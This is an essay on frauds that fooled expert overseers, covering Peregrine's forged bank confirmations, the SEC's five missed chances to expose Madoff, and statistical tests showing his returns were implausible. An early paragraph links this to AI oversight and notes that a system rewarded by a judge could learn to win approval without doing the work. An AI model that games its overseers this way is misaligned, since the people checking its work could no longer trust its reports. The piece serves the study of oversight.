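# Elaborate frauds that convinced expert overseers

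## Who checks a company's claims, and what a fraud must get past

A company's managers know far more about its money than outsiders do, because they keep the ledgers, sign the contracts, open the bank accounts and write the reports. An investor who wants to know whether the profits are real has to rely partly on what managers say and partly on people who check it. An overseer is anyone whose job or interest is to check such claims: a director, an auditor, a regulator, an investor, a scientific reviewer or a hostile critic.

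Some frauds have satisfied nearly all of these people for years. Bernard Madoff, a New York money manager, sent his clients statements of trades that never happened. Enron (an American energy company), Theranos (a blood-testing start-up) and Wirecard (a German payments firm) each had a board, professional advisers and admirers with good credentials. The overseers in these cases held meetings, read documents and asked questions, and most of them accepted the answers.

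These cases raise the question of when it is easier to convince an overseer than to deliver what one claims. A claim is correct if the money, the trades or the working machine exist, and convincing if the overseer accepts it. The two usually go together, because the simplest way to show that you have the money is to have it. People who study the oversight of AI ask the same question. Developers train AI systems partly by rewarding answers that a judge (a person or another model) approves, and a system trained that way could learn to win approval without doing the work. Fraud gives these researchers a long record of attempts to deceive expert checkers, and in most cases the truth eventually came out.

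### Fraud, error, failure and aggressive accounting

Legal definitions of fraud vary, but *AS 2401* gives a workable one for company accounts. It is the fraud standard of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of companies listed in the United States. It defines fraud as a deliberate act that leaves the financial statements materially wrong, meaning wrong by enough to matter to someone deciding whether to invest. The act may be false reporting or theft concealed in the accounts.

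An honest error can produce the same wrong number as a fraud. If a clerk types $10 million instead of $1 million by mistake and an executive does it on purpose, the ledgers are identical, so an overseer can rarely identify fraud from the ledger alone. Instead, the overseer finds red flags, such as a missing contract or a ledger that will not reconcile, which warrant investigation but do not prove fraud. The PCAOB reminds auditors that people lose documents and make honest mistakes, and that even an employee who reports a fraud may be wrong or have a motive for a false accusation.

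A company can lose all its investors' money without defrauding anybody. In most American states, the business judgment rule gives directors broad freedom to make decisions in good faith, absent evidence of fraud, gross negligence or other misconduct, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* (2002). Failure becomes fraud when someone hides it. Russell Wasendorf, who founded the Iowa futures broker Peregrine Financial Group, had run short of capital earlier in his career. In a confession he wrote in 2012, quoted by the Associated Press reporter Foley (2012) in *Prosecutor*, he described his choice as, "Should I go out of business or cheat?" He chose to cheat and forged bank statements for nearly twenty years.

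Aggressive accounting is the hardest category to place. Accounting rules leave room for judgment about matters such as when a sale counts as income or what a long contract is worth, and managers may pick the most flattering answer allowed. If they disclose the choice, investors may still lose money, but the facts haven't been hidden from them, and a careful reader can redo the calculations with a more pessimistic assumption.

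People committing fraud often persuade themselves that their accounting is acceptable. The PCAOB gives two typical rationalizations: that an indefensible interpretation is merely aggressive, and that a false figure is temporary and will correct itself when business improves. Following each rule to the letter is not always enough, either. The Senate subcommittee cited a 1969 appeals court decision that treated technical compliance as evidence of good faith, but not as conclusive evidence. The critical test was whether the statements as a whole gave a fair picture of the company. Much of what Enron's managers did relied on aggressive interpretations and technical compliance, and the board knew about and approved a good deal of it.

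### What each overseer looks at, and who pays

Shareholders elect the board of directors. In the United States, the directors choose and pay the senior executives, review strategy, evaluate the outside auditor and oversee the financial statements. The company pays the directors, most of whom have other jobs. They learn about the business largely from papers and presentations that the executives prepare.

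A smaller group of directors, the audit committee, watches the accounts more closely. After the Enron scandal, Congress strengthened these committees through the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. *Listing standards relating to audit committees*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires committee members at a listed company to be independent, with some exceptions. Independent members may not take consulting or advisory fees from the company. The committee hires the outside auditor, sets the fee and settles the auditor's disputes with management. It must also give employees a way to report concerns about the accounts anonymously.

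The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the main American regulator of listed companies, explained the rule in *Standards Relating to Listed Company Audit Committees* (2003), the release that adopted it. It reasoned that an auditor who sees management as an employer with the power to hire and fire may not have much incentive to raise concerns. The rule therefore put an audit committee of independent directors in charge of the auditor, though the company still pays the auditor. The SEC also conceded that the committee depends to a degree on what management and the auditors tell it, and gave this as a reason for the complaints channel.

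The outside auditor is an accounting firm that examines the annual financial statements and gives an opinion on them. Its task is to obtain "reasonable assurance" that the statements are free of material misstatement. The PCAOB describes this as a high but not absolute level of assurance. A clean opinion is therefore weaker than a finding that there was no fraud. Management and the board are primarily responsible for preventing and detecting fraud, as the IAASB (2025), which sets international auditing standards, restated when it revised its fraud standard.

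The PCAOB suggests many checks for an auditor who suspects something is wrong, such as turning up unannounced to count stock, opening the boxes, checking whether the goods are stacked in hollow squares, comparing profit margins month by month and telephoning major customers. But it also acknowledges that audits rarely involve authenticating documents, and that auditors aren't trained as experts in doing so. If several managers give the same false explanation, or an outsider colludes with them, an auditor can carry out the audit properly and still believe something false.

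At larger listed companies, American auditors also test internal controls, which are procedures meant to stop, for example, one person from moving money alone. In May 2026 the SEC proposed exempting most listed companies from this test, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Proposes Scaling Back Auditor Testing of Fraud Safeguards* (2026). The Center for Audit Quality (2026), which represents the audit profession, called the test an important protection for investors and argued for narrower reforms.

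The SEC's own reviewers check whether a company's filings follow the rules and make sense. They don't judge whether its shares are a good investment, and a completed review does not guarantee that the disclosure is accurate or complete, according to the SEC's *Filing Review Process* (2019). The SEC Office of Inspector General's *Improved Documentation and Guidance Can Help Strengthen Corporation Finance’s Disclosure Review Program* (2025) counted just under 300 staff for more than 7,400 companies, or roughly 25 companies each. The staff must review every company's annual report at least once every three years, and they usually review only the financial statements and related disclosures. Of 43 such reviews that the inspectors examined, only about 40 percent had a record of how the reviewer decided what to cover. Congress sets the SEC's budget, so companies don't pay their own reviewers. Other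 SEC staff have stronger powers and can inspect investment firms on site and, in a formal investigation, demand records and sworn testimony.

Analysts forecast companies' profits and estimate what their shares are worth. Some work for banks and brokers that publish research for clients, and a bank may also be seeking fees from the company its analysts write about. Others work for investment funds and advise only their employer. Both kinds start from the published accounts and add conversations with managers and data about the industry, but they have no right to inspect the company's internal financial records.

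Investors have the most to lose. Investors in a listed company see an annual report with audited financial statements, unaudited quarterly reports, and announcements of major events. A private company publishes much less, so before investing they see whatever the company agrees to show them. A large investor can refuse to invest until the company shows more.

These six checks are nominally separate, but they can all depend largely on the auditor's work. Investors rely on analysts, who start from the audited accounts, and the SEC's reviewers read the same accounts. The audit committee hears from management and the auditor, and the auditor often works from documents the company supplied. Once a forged document gets past the auditor, the others may never see anything that contradicts it.

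### Matching documents and asking the bank

Suppose a company claims to have $10 million in a bank account. The auditor asks for the bank statement, and the finance department gives her a copy that shows $10 million. The ledger and the monthly reconciliation between the two show the same amount. Comparing the three records is a decent test for mistakes, because a clerk who adds a zero in one place will probably not add it in all three. But it is a very weak test for fraud, because anyone who takes the trouble to forge a bank statement will make the ledger match.

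Now suppose she finds the bank's address without the company's help and writes to ask what the balance was on December 31, leaving the amount blank for the bank to fill in. The bank replies directly to her that the balance was $200,000. This settles the question, which no number of matching documents could do. Her evidence is an independent confirmation, meaning that she obtained it directly from a party the claimant does not control.

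How much an auditor learns from a test depends on the gap between how often honest companies pass it and how often liars do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one company in 100 is lying about its bank balance. Honest companies produce a matching copy 99 percent of the time, and skilled forgers do so 95 percent of the time. After seeing a matching copy, the auditor should lower her estimate of the chance of a lie only from 1 percent to 0.96 percent. If a liar has only a 2 percent chance of getting a matching reply from the bank itself, such a reply lowers the chance of a lie to about one in 5,000.

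Wasendorf's fraud depended on his auditor not finding the bank's address herself. He ordered that the bank's statements come to him unopened, and he replaced them with forgeries he made using a scanner, a printer and computer software. His auditor thought she had written to the bank to confirm the balance. The CFTC (2013), the federal regulator of futures trading, found that she had let Peregrine's accounting staff prepare the request and choose the recipient, and had then posted it in an envelope they gave her. It went to a post office box that Wasendorf secretly controlled, and he forged a bank employee's signature to confirm his own false balance.

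The National Futures Association, the industry's self-regulator, was deceived the same way. In 2010 and 2011 its staff mailed their own confirmation requests to a post office box they had found on a letter supposedly from the bank. The association's president told a Senate committee that banks commonly use such boxes to handle the volume of paperwork (Roth, 2012, *Testimony of Daniel J. Roth*). In the summer of 2012, the association moved to a web-based confirmation system. Wasendorf gave the authorization it needed on Sunday, July 8, and attempted suicide the next day, leaving a confession. Association officials told Peregrine's staff to go to the bank and put the manager on the phone. The manager said the account held about $5 million, though Peregrine had reported that it held just over half of its customers' roughly $380 million.

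The CFTC put the overstatement in Peregrine's 2011 accounts at more than $215 million. Wasendorf would have needed roughly that much money to make his claim correct, but he needed only some office equipment and a rented mailbox to make it convincing. If the auditor had looked up the bank's address, Wasendorf would have had to corrupt someone at the bank or find the money, and either would have been much harder.

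American auditors have had to confirm receivables, the money that customers owe a company, since 1939. The profession introduced the requirement after a fraud at McKesson & Robbins, a drug company whose auditors had failed to detect invented stock and receivables, according to the SEC's *Notice of Filing of Proposed Rules on the Auditor's Use of Confirmation* (2023). Many large audit firms also had policies of confirming cash, but the first explicit requirement to do so in the American standards for listed companies is in the PCAOB's *AS 2310* (2023), which applies to fiscal years ending on or after June 15, 2025. Auditors must now confirm cash held by third parties or get the same evidence directly from the outside source, for instance by viewing the balance on the bank's own secure website. When they request a confirmation, they must make sure the address is right, and send the request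 and receive the reply themselves. A reply from an unexpected address, or one without a signature, counts as a sign that someone may have intercepted it.

Auditors do not always follow this rule. Under the older standard, they were already supposed to keep control of the confirmation process, but PCAOB inspectors still found company staff helping to send or receive confirmations.

Even a well-run confirmation may establish only that the money was in the bank on December 31. The company may have borrowed it for the week or pledged it to a lender, so the PCAOB tells auditors to consider asking about loans and guarantees as well. Someone at the bank may also be helping with the fraud. For many other claims, nobody outside the company has a record to check. Examples are the eventual value of a twenty-year energy contract and the accuracy of a new blood-testing machine that its inventor won't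 let anyone else test.

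## Madoff and the SEC: five inquiries that never confirmed a trade

Bernard Madoff told his clients that he was holding billions of dollars' worth of shares for them, and an outsider had records that could show whether he was. The Depository Trust Company (DTC) in New York holds shares on behalf of brokers and records how many each broker has. Anyone at the SEC could have asked DTC about Madoff's holdings. SEC staff looked into his business five times between 1992 and 2008, but they never got an answer from DTC itself.

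Most of what the public knows about these inquiries comes from H. David Kotz, then the inspector general, or internal watchdog, of the SEC. His office searched about 3.7 million emails, questioned 122 people and wrote a report of more than 450 pages. *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz* (2009) summarized the findings for the Senate Banking Committee nine months after Madoff confessed.

### A real business and a false one

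Madoff founded his firm in 1960 with $5,000 of savings and built it into one of the largest market makers in over-the-counter shares, according to *The Madoff Case*, an online history. A market maker stands ready to buy or sell a share at quoted prices and earns the small difference between them. This business was real and made Madoff prominent. He chaired the NASDAQ stock market and sat on SEC advisory committees. The market-making staff worked on the 18th and 19th floors of a Manhattan tower. A handful of clerks and one programmer ran his other business, which managed money for clients, behind a locked door on the 17th floor. This second business was a Ponzi scheme, which paid earlier investors with money from later ones and reported invented profits.

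Madoff called his strategy a split-strike conversion. According to notes SEC staff took in 2006, he said he bought about 35 stocks that tended to move with the S&P 500 index. He said he also bought put options, which pay out if the index falls below a set level, and sold call options, which bring in cash in exchange for giving up any gains above a set level. The options limit how much such a portfolio can gain or lose, but it should still lose something when the market falls. Madoff said he avoided those losses by timing his trades so that he held shares when the market rose and cash when it fell.

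Much of the money reached Madoff through feeder funds, which collect investors' money and pass it to another manager. In its notes, the SEC put the total at $9 billion to $15 billion, from about 16 hedge fund clients. But Harry Markopolos, a Boston investment analyst who became Madoff's most persistent critic, counted more than 339 funds in over 40 countries that brought him investors, according to the Senate Banking Committee's hearing record, *Oversight of the Securities and Exchange Commission's Failure* (2010). Madoff charged his clients 4 cents a share and $1 per option contract, rather than a percentage of their assets or profits. The SEC staff noted that he did this to avoid being classed as an investment adviser, which would have meant registering with the agency.

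### Six complaints and two articles

The first complaint, in 1992, was about an unregistered investment company that offered "special" customers investments it called "100%" safe, with high and very steady returns. The SEC suspected a Ponzi scheme, then learned that the company had placed all the money with Madoff and claimed to have gone years without a loss.

Markopolos sent the SEC three versions of his complaint, in May 2000, March 2001 and October 2005. The last, titled "The World's Largest Hedge Fund is a Fraud", listed about 30 red flags. He argued that nobody could earn returns as steady as Madoff's and that Madoff could not be trading as many options as he claimed. Markopolos thought it "highly likely" that Madoff was running a Ponzi scheme. The other explanation he offered was front-running, which means trading ahead of a customer's order to profit from the price change the order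 will cause. Madoff could have done this because his market-making firm saw a great many customer orders, but Markopolos thought it unlikely.

The first two versions of Markopolos's complaint led to none of the five inquiries. Staff in the SEC's Boston office understood his analysis and wanted to act on it, but the agency was worried at the time about regional offices hoarding cases, and Madoff was in New York. The head of the Boston office emailed the head of the New York office to stress how serious the complaint was, and some weeks later Boston checked that New York had assigned it. Kotz told the senators that if Boston had kept the case, it would probably have uncovered the fraud.

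In May 2003, a respected hedge fund manager wrote to the SEC that he doubted Madoff was trading as many options as he claimed. He added that nobody else could reproduce Madoff's returns, which had shown no correlation with the stock market in over ten years. An SEC manager recognized these as signs of a Ponzi scheme.

In April 2004, SEC examiners on a routine visit to another investment firm found internal emails about the firm's money with Madoff. The firm's employees had used public information to work out, step by step, that he must be misrepresenting his options trades. The options exchanges did not have enough volume for trades of that size. If he was trading privately instead, somebody had to be taking the other side, and the employees found it inconceivable that anyone was.

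The fifth complaint came in October 2005 from an anonymous investor who had withdrawn more than $5 million and suspected "a highly sophisticated scheme on a massive scale." The sixth came in December 2006 from a "concerned citizen" who alleged that Madoff had mixed a dead client's fortune with his firm's funds. The same person wrote again in March 2008 to add that Madoff kept two sets of records, one on a computer he always carried. Kotz did not trace any of the inquiries to these letters.

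The SEC also knew of two 2001 articles in the financial press. One raised the questions of how Madoff could move in and out of the market without noticeably affecting prices, and why nobody had matched his results with the same strategy. The other quoted a former investor who called it "a bit naïve" to take the split-strike conversion at face value. Outside experts from FTI Consulting, hired by the inspector general, concluded in the SEC Office of Inspector General's *Review and Analysis of OCIE Examinations of Bernard L. Madoff Investment Securities* (2009) that the articles alone had enough detail to justify a closer look.

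### Five chances to ask someone else

The 1992 complaint led to an investigation of Madoff's associate and an examination of Madoff's firm. The examiners rightly sought DTC's records but got them from Madoff. Kotz thought there was an "excellent chance" that the SEC would have uncovered the scheme that year if it had gone to DTC. Peregrine's auditor made the same kind of mistake with her letter to the bank.

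The SEC also made sure the associate's customers got their money back. The repayment looked like evidence that the money had been there all along, and the staff seem not to have considered that Madoff might have taken it from other clients. The examiners and investigators don't seem to have shared much information. One former SEC lawyer, shown the examiners' memo years later, said he never would have seen it because it was in "a completely different branch," according to interview notes in the SEC exhibits.

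The hedge fund manager's complaint of May 2003 led staff in Washington to conduct an examination, mainly in 2004, that concentrated on front-running. They drafted a letter asking the NASD, the brokers' self-regulator, for data on Madoff's trades, but did not send it because they thought the data would take too long to review. The NASD would have had some trades to report, because Madoff's market makers did trade, but the amounts would have been far below what he was reporting to his clients.

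The emails from April 2004 led to a nearly identical examination, run by the SEC's New York office, mostly in 2005. For a time both examinations were open and neither office knew about the other's. The SEC had a database of examinations, but one team hadn't entered its own and the other hadn't checked. The examiners learned of the overlap from Madoff. When they were about to confront him with inconsistencies in his answers, he told them he had already given the material to their colleagues. Kotz told the Senate Banking Committee that the examiners were embarrassed, and that it is hard to keep up momentum when the person you are examining seems to know more than you do.

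An assistant director in the SEC's New York office wrote to a financial institution that Madoff said he used to clear his trades (complete the exchange of shares and money), asking for records of trades made for certain feeder funds. The institution replied that Madoff's account showed no transactions in the period in question. The assistant director assumed that Madoff must have used a foreign broker instead, according to the inspector general's summary, excerpted in Hedge Fund Law Blog's *SEC's Madoff Investigation = Stunning Failure*. The examiners on the case did not recall seeing the reply.

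Neither team asked the feeder funds for their records. The New York team believed it might be legally liable if it contacted them, although several of Madoff's clients were SEC-registered funds whose books the agency had the right to see. The SEC Office of Inspector General found that both teams also ignored two complaints that Madoff's auditor was not independent.

Markopolos's 2005 complaint went to the Enforcement Division, which brings cases against violators. Its investigators asked the NASD whether Madoff had held any options on a particular date. The NASD reported that he had not, and the investigators did not follow up. They drafted a letter to the European firms that were supposedly on the other side of his trades, but decided not to send it. Two days before they were due to question Madoff under oath, they telephoned an NASD official with what the official called "extremely basic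 questions" about options. He advised them to do more homework first, and later testified that he and a colleague hung up "shaking our heads."

Madoff testified in May 2006 without a lawyer, partly to give the impression that he had nothing to hide, according to CBS News' *Madoff Thought SEC Was in the Dark*. He said that all his clients' trades cleared through his account at DTC and that DTC held their shares separately from the firm's own, and he gave the investigators the account number. This testimony should have ruled out the foreign broker as an excuse. DTC would have had a record of the shares wherever Madoff had bought them, but nobody contacted DTC.

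The investigators spent most of their time on whether Madoff should register as an investment adviser and whether the funds that invested with him had disclosed enough to their own investors. He registered in 2006, but the SEC unit that examines advisers did not examine him afterward. The fraud lasted until December 2008, when clients tried to withdraw more money than he had.

### Madoff's own account

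Kotz interviewed Madoff in June 2009, three months after his guilty plea. Madoff said he had twice thought "the jig was up," according to a summary of the interview in Truthout's *Ponzi Schemer Madoff Describes SEC Investigator as an "Idiot"*. The first time was while examiners were at his office, because he assumed they would routinely check with a third party. The second was when investigators asked for his DTC account number. "I thought it was the end game, over," he said. He expected them to call DTC on Monday morning and was "astonished" when they didn't.

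Madoff was scathing about two examiners who had spent two months at his firm. By his account, they spent 90 percent of their time on emails and much of the rest on expense invoices, canceled checks and phone bills. He said looking at DTC's records was "Accounting 101," and that he had no fake DTC records ready in case anyone asked.

Madoff had lied to regulators for years and may have enjoyed belittling them, so his account should be treated with some caution. He also said that he gave examiners no false documents except client statements, which is hard to reconcile with the DTC records he gave the SEC in 1992. But there is better evidence than his word on the main point. Kotz's office obtained DTC's records for several dates, including the day Madoff testified, and compared them with his clients' statements. The staff saw at once that he was trading nowhere near the volume he claimed. DTC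 provided the records readily, and Kotz said the SEC would not have needed a subpoena.

The FTI experts ran a similar test on data from 2005. They compared the trades on account statements for Kingate, a feeder fund, over a few days in March with those that Madoff's firm had actually cleared. They concluded, a little more cautiously than Kotz, that the comparison would have raised a significant red flag, and that further inquiry would then probably have exposed the Ponzi scheme, or at least the fictitious trades.

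### Why the staff believed him

Kotz looked for the corruption that many people first suspected, but he found no improper influence from senior officials or from one SEC official's romantic relationship with Madoff's niece, whom the official later married. Markopolos agreed, though he had more reason than most to suspect it. Many of the junior staff had worked hard, but Kotz said they "spent a lot of time spinning their wheels."

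Nobody on the SEC's Enforcement team had investigated a Ponzi scheme before, and the lawyers were generalists who knew little about options. When they asked Madoff how he timed the market so well, he said he had a gut feel for it from standing on the trading floor. An options trader would have found this absurd, but the investigators accepted it because they did not realize how unusual his results were. Staff also came up with their own explanations. SEC notes from May 2006 record a suggestion that Madoff might be buying shares cheaply in Europe when news came out after the American markets closed, then selling them once New York opened.

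It was reasonable to suspect Madoff of front-running, or buying shares just before his customers did, but looking for it meant assuming that the trades existed. An examiner checking for it would ask about the timing of his orders without thinking to ask whether he had placed any. Madoff encouraged this focus. When junior examiners wanted to look further, their supervisors told them that it was outside the scope of the examination.

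Madoff's reputation also helped him. He dealt with the examiners himself for hours a day, dropped names and told them he was on the shortlist to be the next chairman of the SEC. He became aggressive when they asked for something he did not want to provide, and the examiners' superiors gave them little support. The investigators showed Markopolos much less deference, discounting him because he was not an insider and had mentioned a bounty. Kotz pointed out that Markopolos could have collected a bounty only if Madoff was front-running, which Markopolos himself thought unlikely.

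Lack of time also discouraged checking. The staff expected a huge amount of data from outside sources and had little time to read it, because supervisors cared about how many examinations they finished each year. One team wanted to stay longer at Madoff's firm but had to move on to the next job. Skipping the checks did not save time in the end, because the SEC spent years on Madoff.

### Incompetence or a badly designed system

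Kotz gave the SEC an F for its work on Madoff. Senator Charles Schumer said that a 15-year-old would have known to do some of the follow-up that the SEC didn't do. Both criticisms seem fair, but incompetence doesn't fully explain the failure. Kotz estimated that more than 20 people had made mistakes. They worked in different offices over 16 years but made much the same mistakes, which suggests that something about the SEC was causing them.

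The SEC had few rules that would have caught an individual's error. During the 2004 and 2005 examinations, its examinations office had no formal procedures for handling tips, planning an examination or recording how it had resolved the original complaint. Examiners decided for themselves whether to verify anything with a third party. Junior and mid-level staff decided whether to open and close cases, and the commissioners never heard about Markopolos's complaint. The system also moved the case away from capable staff in the Boston office.

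Several senators argued about the SEC's funding. Schumer noted that the SEC had 3,650 staff to oversee 35,000 entities, and the agency was receiving more than 700,000 tips and complaints a year. Under that load, staff have to set most tips aside, and someone who assumes that a famous financier is honest will usually be right. But SEC employees who handled complaints for a living told Kotz that they had never seen one as detailed as Markopolos's. Kotz accepted that understaffing had played a part, but said that more people doing the wrong things would not have helped.

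He also agreed with the committee's chairman that a single phone call or letter would have exposed the fraud. That may be too optimistic. Two outsiders did answer the SEC's questions, and both contradicted Madoff, one reporting no transactions and the other no options. The staff explained one reply away and did not pursue the other, and they might have done the same with a reply from DTC. A requirement to ask a third party would have helped, but the SEC also needed to decide beforehand what answer would mean that Madoff was lying.

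Many private firms with less power than the SEC looked at Madoff's strategy, didn't believe it and declined to invest. Their task was easier in one respect, because an investor can act on a suspicion, while a regulator has to prove a violation. Many suspected something illegal, though not a Ponzi scheme, and were nervous about speaking up. Some called Kotz's office after the report came out to make sure it didn't name them.

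The failed inquiries also made some investors more confident in Madoff. He told hesitant investors that the SEC had examined him, and some invested because of it. One sophisticated hedge fund investor had read Markopolos's complaint but still felt sure that Madoff was not running a Ponzi scheme, reasoning that the SEC would have looked at the complaint carefully and caught him.

### What the SEC changed

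The FTI experts made 37 recommendations, and the SEC's examinations office accepted all of them. The experts recommended that staff vet each tip within 30 days and begin any resulting examination within 60. A senior official from outside the team should review the plan, and the team should write a closing report. Half the examiners should earn an industry qualification within three years. The experts also wanted examiners to verify a sample of transactions with an independent third party, and to have direct access to the self-regulators' databases so they could do this quickly.

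The Enforcement Division set up five specialized units, cut its layers of management by almost 40 percent to put experienced investigators back on cases, and created a single office to sort tips. Its director, Robert Khuzami, told the senators that the SEC had brought 45 actions over Ponzi schemes since January 2009, substantially more than in the same period of 2008. This is weak evidence that the reforms worked, because Ponzi schemes tend to run out of money in a financial crisis whether or not anyone is looking for them. A year later, Kotz returned to the same committee to discuss his report on how the SEC had handled warnings about another suspected Ponzi scheme, run by Robert Allen Stanford (*Written Testimony of H. David Kotz*, 2010).

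John Walsh, the acting head of examinations, said his staff now had to routinely contact counterparties, custodians and customers to check that assets existed. Schumer asked him whether examiners had checked with third parties more often when Walsh joined the SEC 20 years earlier. Walsh said he wasn't sure.

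## Madoff's returns: what the numbers alone could prove

DTC's records would have settled whether Madoff was trading, but some people decided he was a fraud without seeing any private records. They had his monthly returns, which the feeder funds showed to prospective investors, and a short description of his strategy. Markopolos began with a feeder fund's one-page marketing document, which referred to Madoff only as "Manager B."

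A track record is suspicious if the returns are so good or so smooth that hardly anyone could have earned them, if they don't match the strategy the manager describes, or if that strategy needs more trades than the market can supply. The third is the strongest evidence, because a manager can't buy more options than exist. The first two may have innocent explanations, since a brilliant manager can earn improbable returns and a secretive one may be using a better strategy than the one he advertises.

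### What a split-strike conversion can earn

Suppose an investor holds shares that track an index, which now stands at 100. She buys a put option that pays her for any fall below 95 by the end of the month, and sells a call option that obliges her to hand over any gain above 105. For simplicity, assume the call brings in exactly what the put costs.

| Index at month's end | Shares | Put | Call | Total |
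|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | −20 | +15 | 0 | −5 |
| 97 | −3 | 0 | 0 | −3 |
| 102 | +2 | 0 | 0 | +2 |
| 115 | +15 | 0 | −10 | +5 |

She can't gain or lose more than 5. Between 95 and 105, neither option pays anything, so she gains or loses the same amount as the index. The index ends most months in this range. According to the monthly figures that Markopolos gave the SEC, in its *Requested Files* (2001), the S&P 500 fell in 26 of the 87 months from January 1993 to March 2000. In 23 of those it fell by less than 5 percent, so a put like hers would have paid nothing at the end of the month.

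She could buy more protection by moving both limits closer to 100, but she would give up more of her gains. *Mr. Madoff's Amazing Returns* (Bernard and Boyle, 2009) shows that if she sets both at exactly 100, she can't lose anything, but she earns only the interest on a safe loan.

### How smooth is too smooth?

Bernard and Boyle studied Fairfield Sentry, one of Madoff's largest feeder funds, over the 215 months from December 1990 to October 2008. The fund reported an average return of 10.59 percent a year, about one percentage point more than the S&P 500. But its volatility (the annualized standard deviation of its returns) was 2.45 percent, against 14.28 percent for the index. It reported gains in 198 of the 215 months, and its worst monthly loss was 0.64 percent, according to Sherwood News.

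The Sharpe ratio is an investment's average return above the risk-free rate, divided by its volatility. The risk-free rate, which is what an investor can earn on something like Treasury bills, was roughly 4.5 percent a year. Fairfield Sentry earned about 6 percentage points more than that, at a volatility of 2.45. Its Sharpe ratio was 2.47, about seven times the index's.

A Sharpe ratio of 2.47 is extraordinary, but it doesn't prove fraud. *Fractional Growth Portfolio Investment* (2021) estimates a ratio of about 2.72 for Medallion, a hugely profitable fund run by Renaissance Technologies, though the estimate relies on a model of how the fund sets its borrowing. An investor who turned down every fund with a ratio above 2 would have avoided Madoff but also missed Medallion. Institutional Investor's *Madoff Tops Charts; Skeptics Ask How* compared Fairfield Sentry with 41 funds that had reported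 returns from July 1989 to February 2001. Fairfield Sentry would have ranked first by Sharpe ratio, but two of the other funds had less volatile returns.

More sophisticated measures of performance don't necessarily help detect fraud. Bernard and Boyle also scored Fairfield Sentry on a measure that four other economists had designed to be hard for managers to manipulate. The fund scored well above the alternatives, with returns worth about 6 percent a year above the risk-free rate to even the most cautious investor. The measure protects investors from managers who use clever trades to make their results look better, but it is calculated from reported returns, so it couldn't protect them from a manager who made those returns up.

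### Returns that did not fit the strategy

Bernard and Boyle then tested whether a split-strike conversion could have produced such returns. They simulated an investor who held the S&P 500 and, each month for the full 215 months, bought a one-month put 5 percent below the current price and sold a one-month call 5 percent above it. They priced the options with the standard Black-Scholes formula and ignored trading costs.

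| | Annual return | Volatility | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairfield Sentry, as reported | 10.59% | 2.45% | 2.47 |
| Simulated split-strike conversion | 11.68% | 10.72% | 0.657 |
| S&P 500 | 9.64% | 14.28% | about 0.36 |

The simulated investor earned more than Madoff's clients thought they were earning, so Madoff's reported average return was plausible. The low volatility he reported was the problem, because the simulated returns were more than four times as volatile.

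Even the simulation overstated the strategy's returns, because it used the same estimate of future volatility to price both options. In practice, investors' demand for crash insurance makes puts expensive relative to calls, which hurts a split-strike investor, who buys puts and sells calls. When Bernard and Boyle used realistic prices, the strategy's return fell by about 5 percentage points a year. If the volatility of its returns stayed about the same, its Sharpe ratio would be around 0.2.

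A different choice of options does not seem to explain Madoff's returns. In February 2009, the risk-software company Riskdata simulated the strategy with many different settings and published the results in *The Madoff Case: Quantitative Beats Qualitative!* The best version did only about as well as the S&P 100, the index that his shares supposedly tracked. Riskdata also searched a database for funds that responded to market movements as Madoff's did. All the close matches were either his own funds or funds that had invested with him. If the strategy had worked, at least a few other managers would probably have found something similar.

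Markopolos could compare Madoff's returns with a real product, because his employer, Rampart, ran a somewhat similar strategy. That strategy earned about two-thirds of the market's return with one-third of the risk, and it lost money when the market fell. Madoff reported 3 losing months in 87, which *Testimony of Harry Markopolos, CFA, CFE* (Markopolos, 2009) compares to a baseball player batting .966. Markopolos also noticed that Madoff claimed to own only 30 to 35 stocks. If one company out of 33 had collapsed, the portfolio would have lost about 3 percent, and options on the whole index would have offset little of that loss. But Madoff's worst month in more than seven years was a loss of 1.44 percent.

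Another of Markopolos's numbers, the correlation between Madoff's returns and the S&P 500, is weaker evidence than it looks. Correlation measures how consistently two things move together, and 100 percent means perfect lockstep. Markopolos testified that the correlation was only 6 percent, when he would have expected about 50 percent and accepted anything from 30 to 60. But the monthly returns he gave the SEC have a correlation with the index of about 40 percent, which is within that range.

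The 6 percent figure seems to be a beta of 0.06, which means that the fund tends to gain an extra 0.06 percent for every extra 1 percent the index gains. Bernard and Boyle, citing Markopolos's 2005 complaint, give 0.06 as the beta and 0.3 as the correlation. Such a low beta is still very suspicious for a strategy that should follow the index one for one in most months. Markopolos was right that the returns didn't fit the strategy, but a skeptical examiner who recalculated his correlation might have dismissed the rest of his case.

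### Could Madoff have timed the market?

Bernard and Boyle concluded that Madoff's returns were "theoretically impossible." Using typical figures for the market's return and volatility, they calculated that no strategy using options on the index could have a Sharpe ratio above about 0.31 over one year. They also found that a split-strike conversion with limits equally far above and below the current price should have a correlation of at least 0.73 with the index.

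These limits apply only to a manager who can't predict prices, and Madoff claimed he could. Bernard and Boyle cite another group's estimate that he would have needed to earn an extra 8.5 percent a year by picking the right stocks, before allowing for the high price of puts. They add that anyone who could do this would not have needed to buy so much protection.

Madoff credited his returns to timing, and one investor told Markopolos that Madoff had moved entirely into cash in July 1998 and December 1999, just before the market fell. This fits his result for August 1998, when the S&P 500 lost 14.58 percent and he reported a gain of 0.30 percent, about what cash would have earned. But in January 2000 the index lost 5.09 percent and he reported a gain of 2.72 percent, more than five times the interest on cash. To earn that, he would have had to buy shares again during the month and profit from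 a temporary rise.

Madoff reported a gain in 23 of the 26 months in which the index fell. If he had tossed a coin each month to choose between shares and cash, his chance of avoiding a loss in at least 23 of those 26 months would have been about one in 23,000. So luck is a poor explanation, but the returns don't rule out skill or inside knowledge.

### More options than existed

Markopolos said there weren't enough options in existence for Madoff to be doing what he described. This argument didn't depend on how skillful Madoff was. According to the marketing document, Madoff bought puts and sold calls covering the full value of his shares. On May 2, 2000, all the outstanding S&P 100 calls at the Chicago Board Options Exchange covered about $8 billion of shares, and all the puts about $9.5 billion. Checking this took Markopolos less than 30 minutes.

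The argument depends on how much money Madoff was managing, which Markopolos had to guess. His notes for the SEC put it at $3 billion to $7 billion, but the accompanying email mentioned over $12 billion. Madoff would have needed about one and a half times as many call options as existed if he managed $12 billion, and more than a third of them if he managed $3 billion. Even the lower figure is very hard to believe, though not impossible, because other traders would have noticed such a big player and moved their prices against him. Markopolos argued that Madoff would have needed many more options to reduce his market exposure to the level his beta implied.

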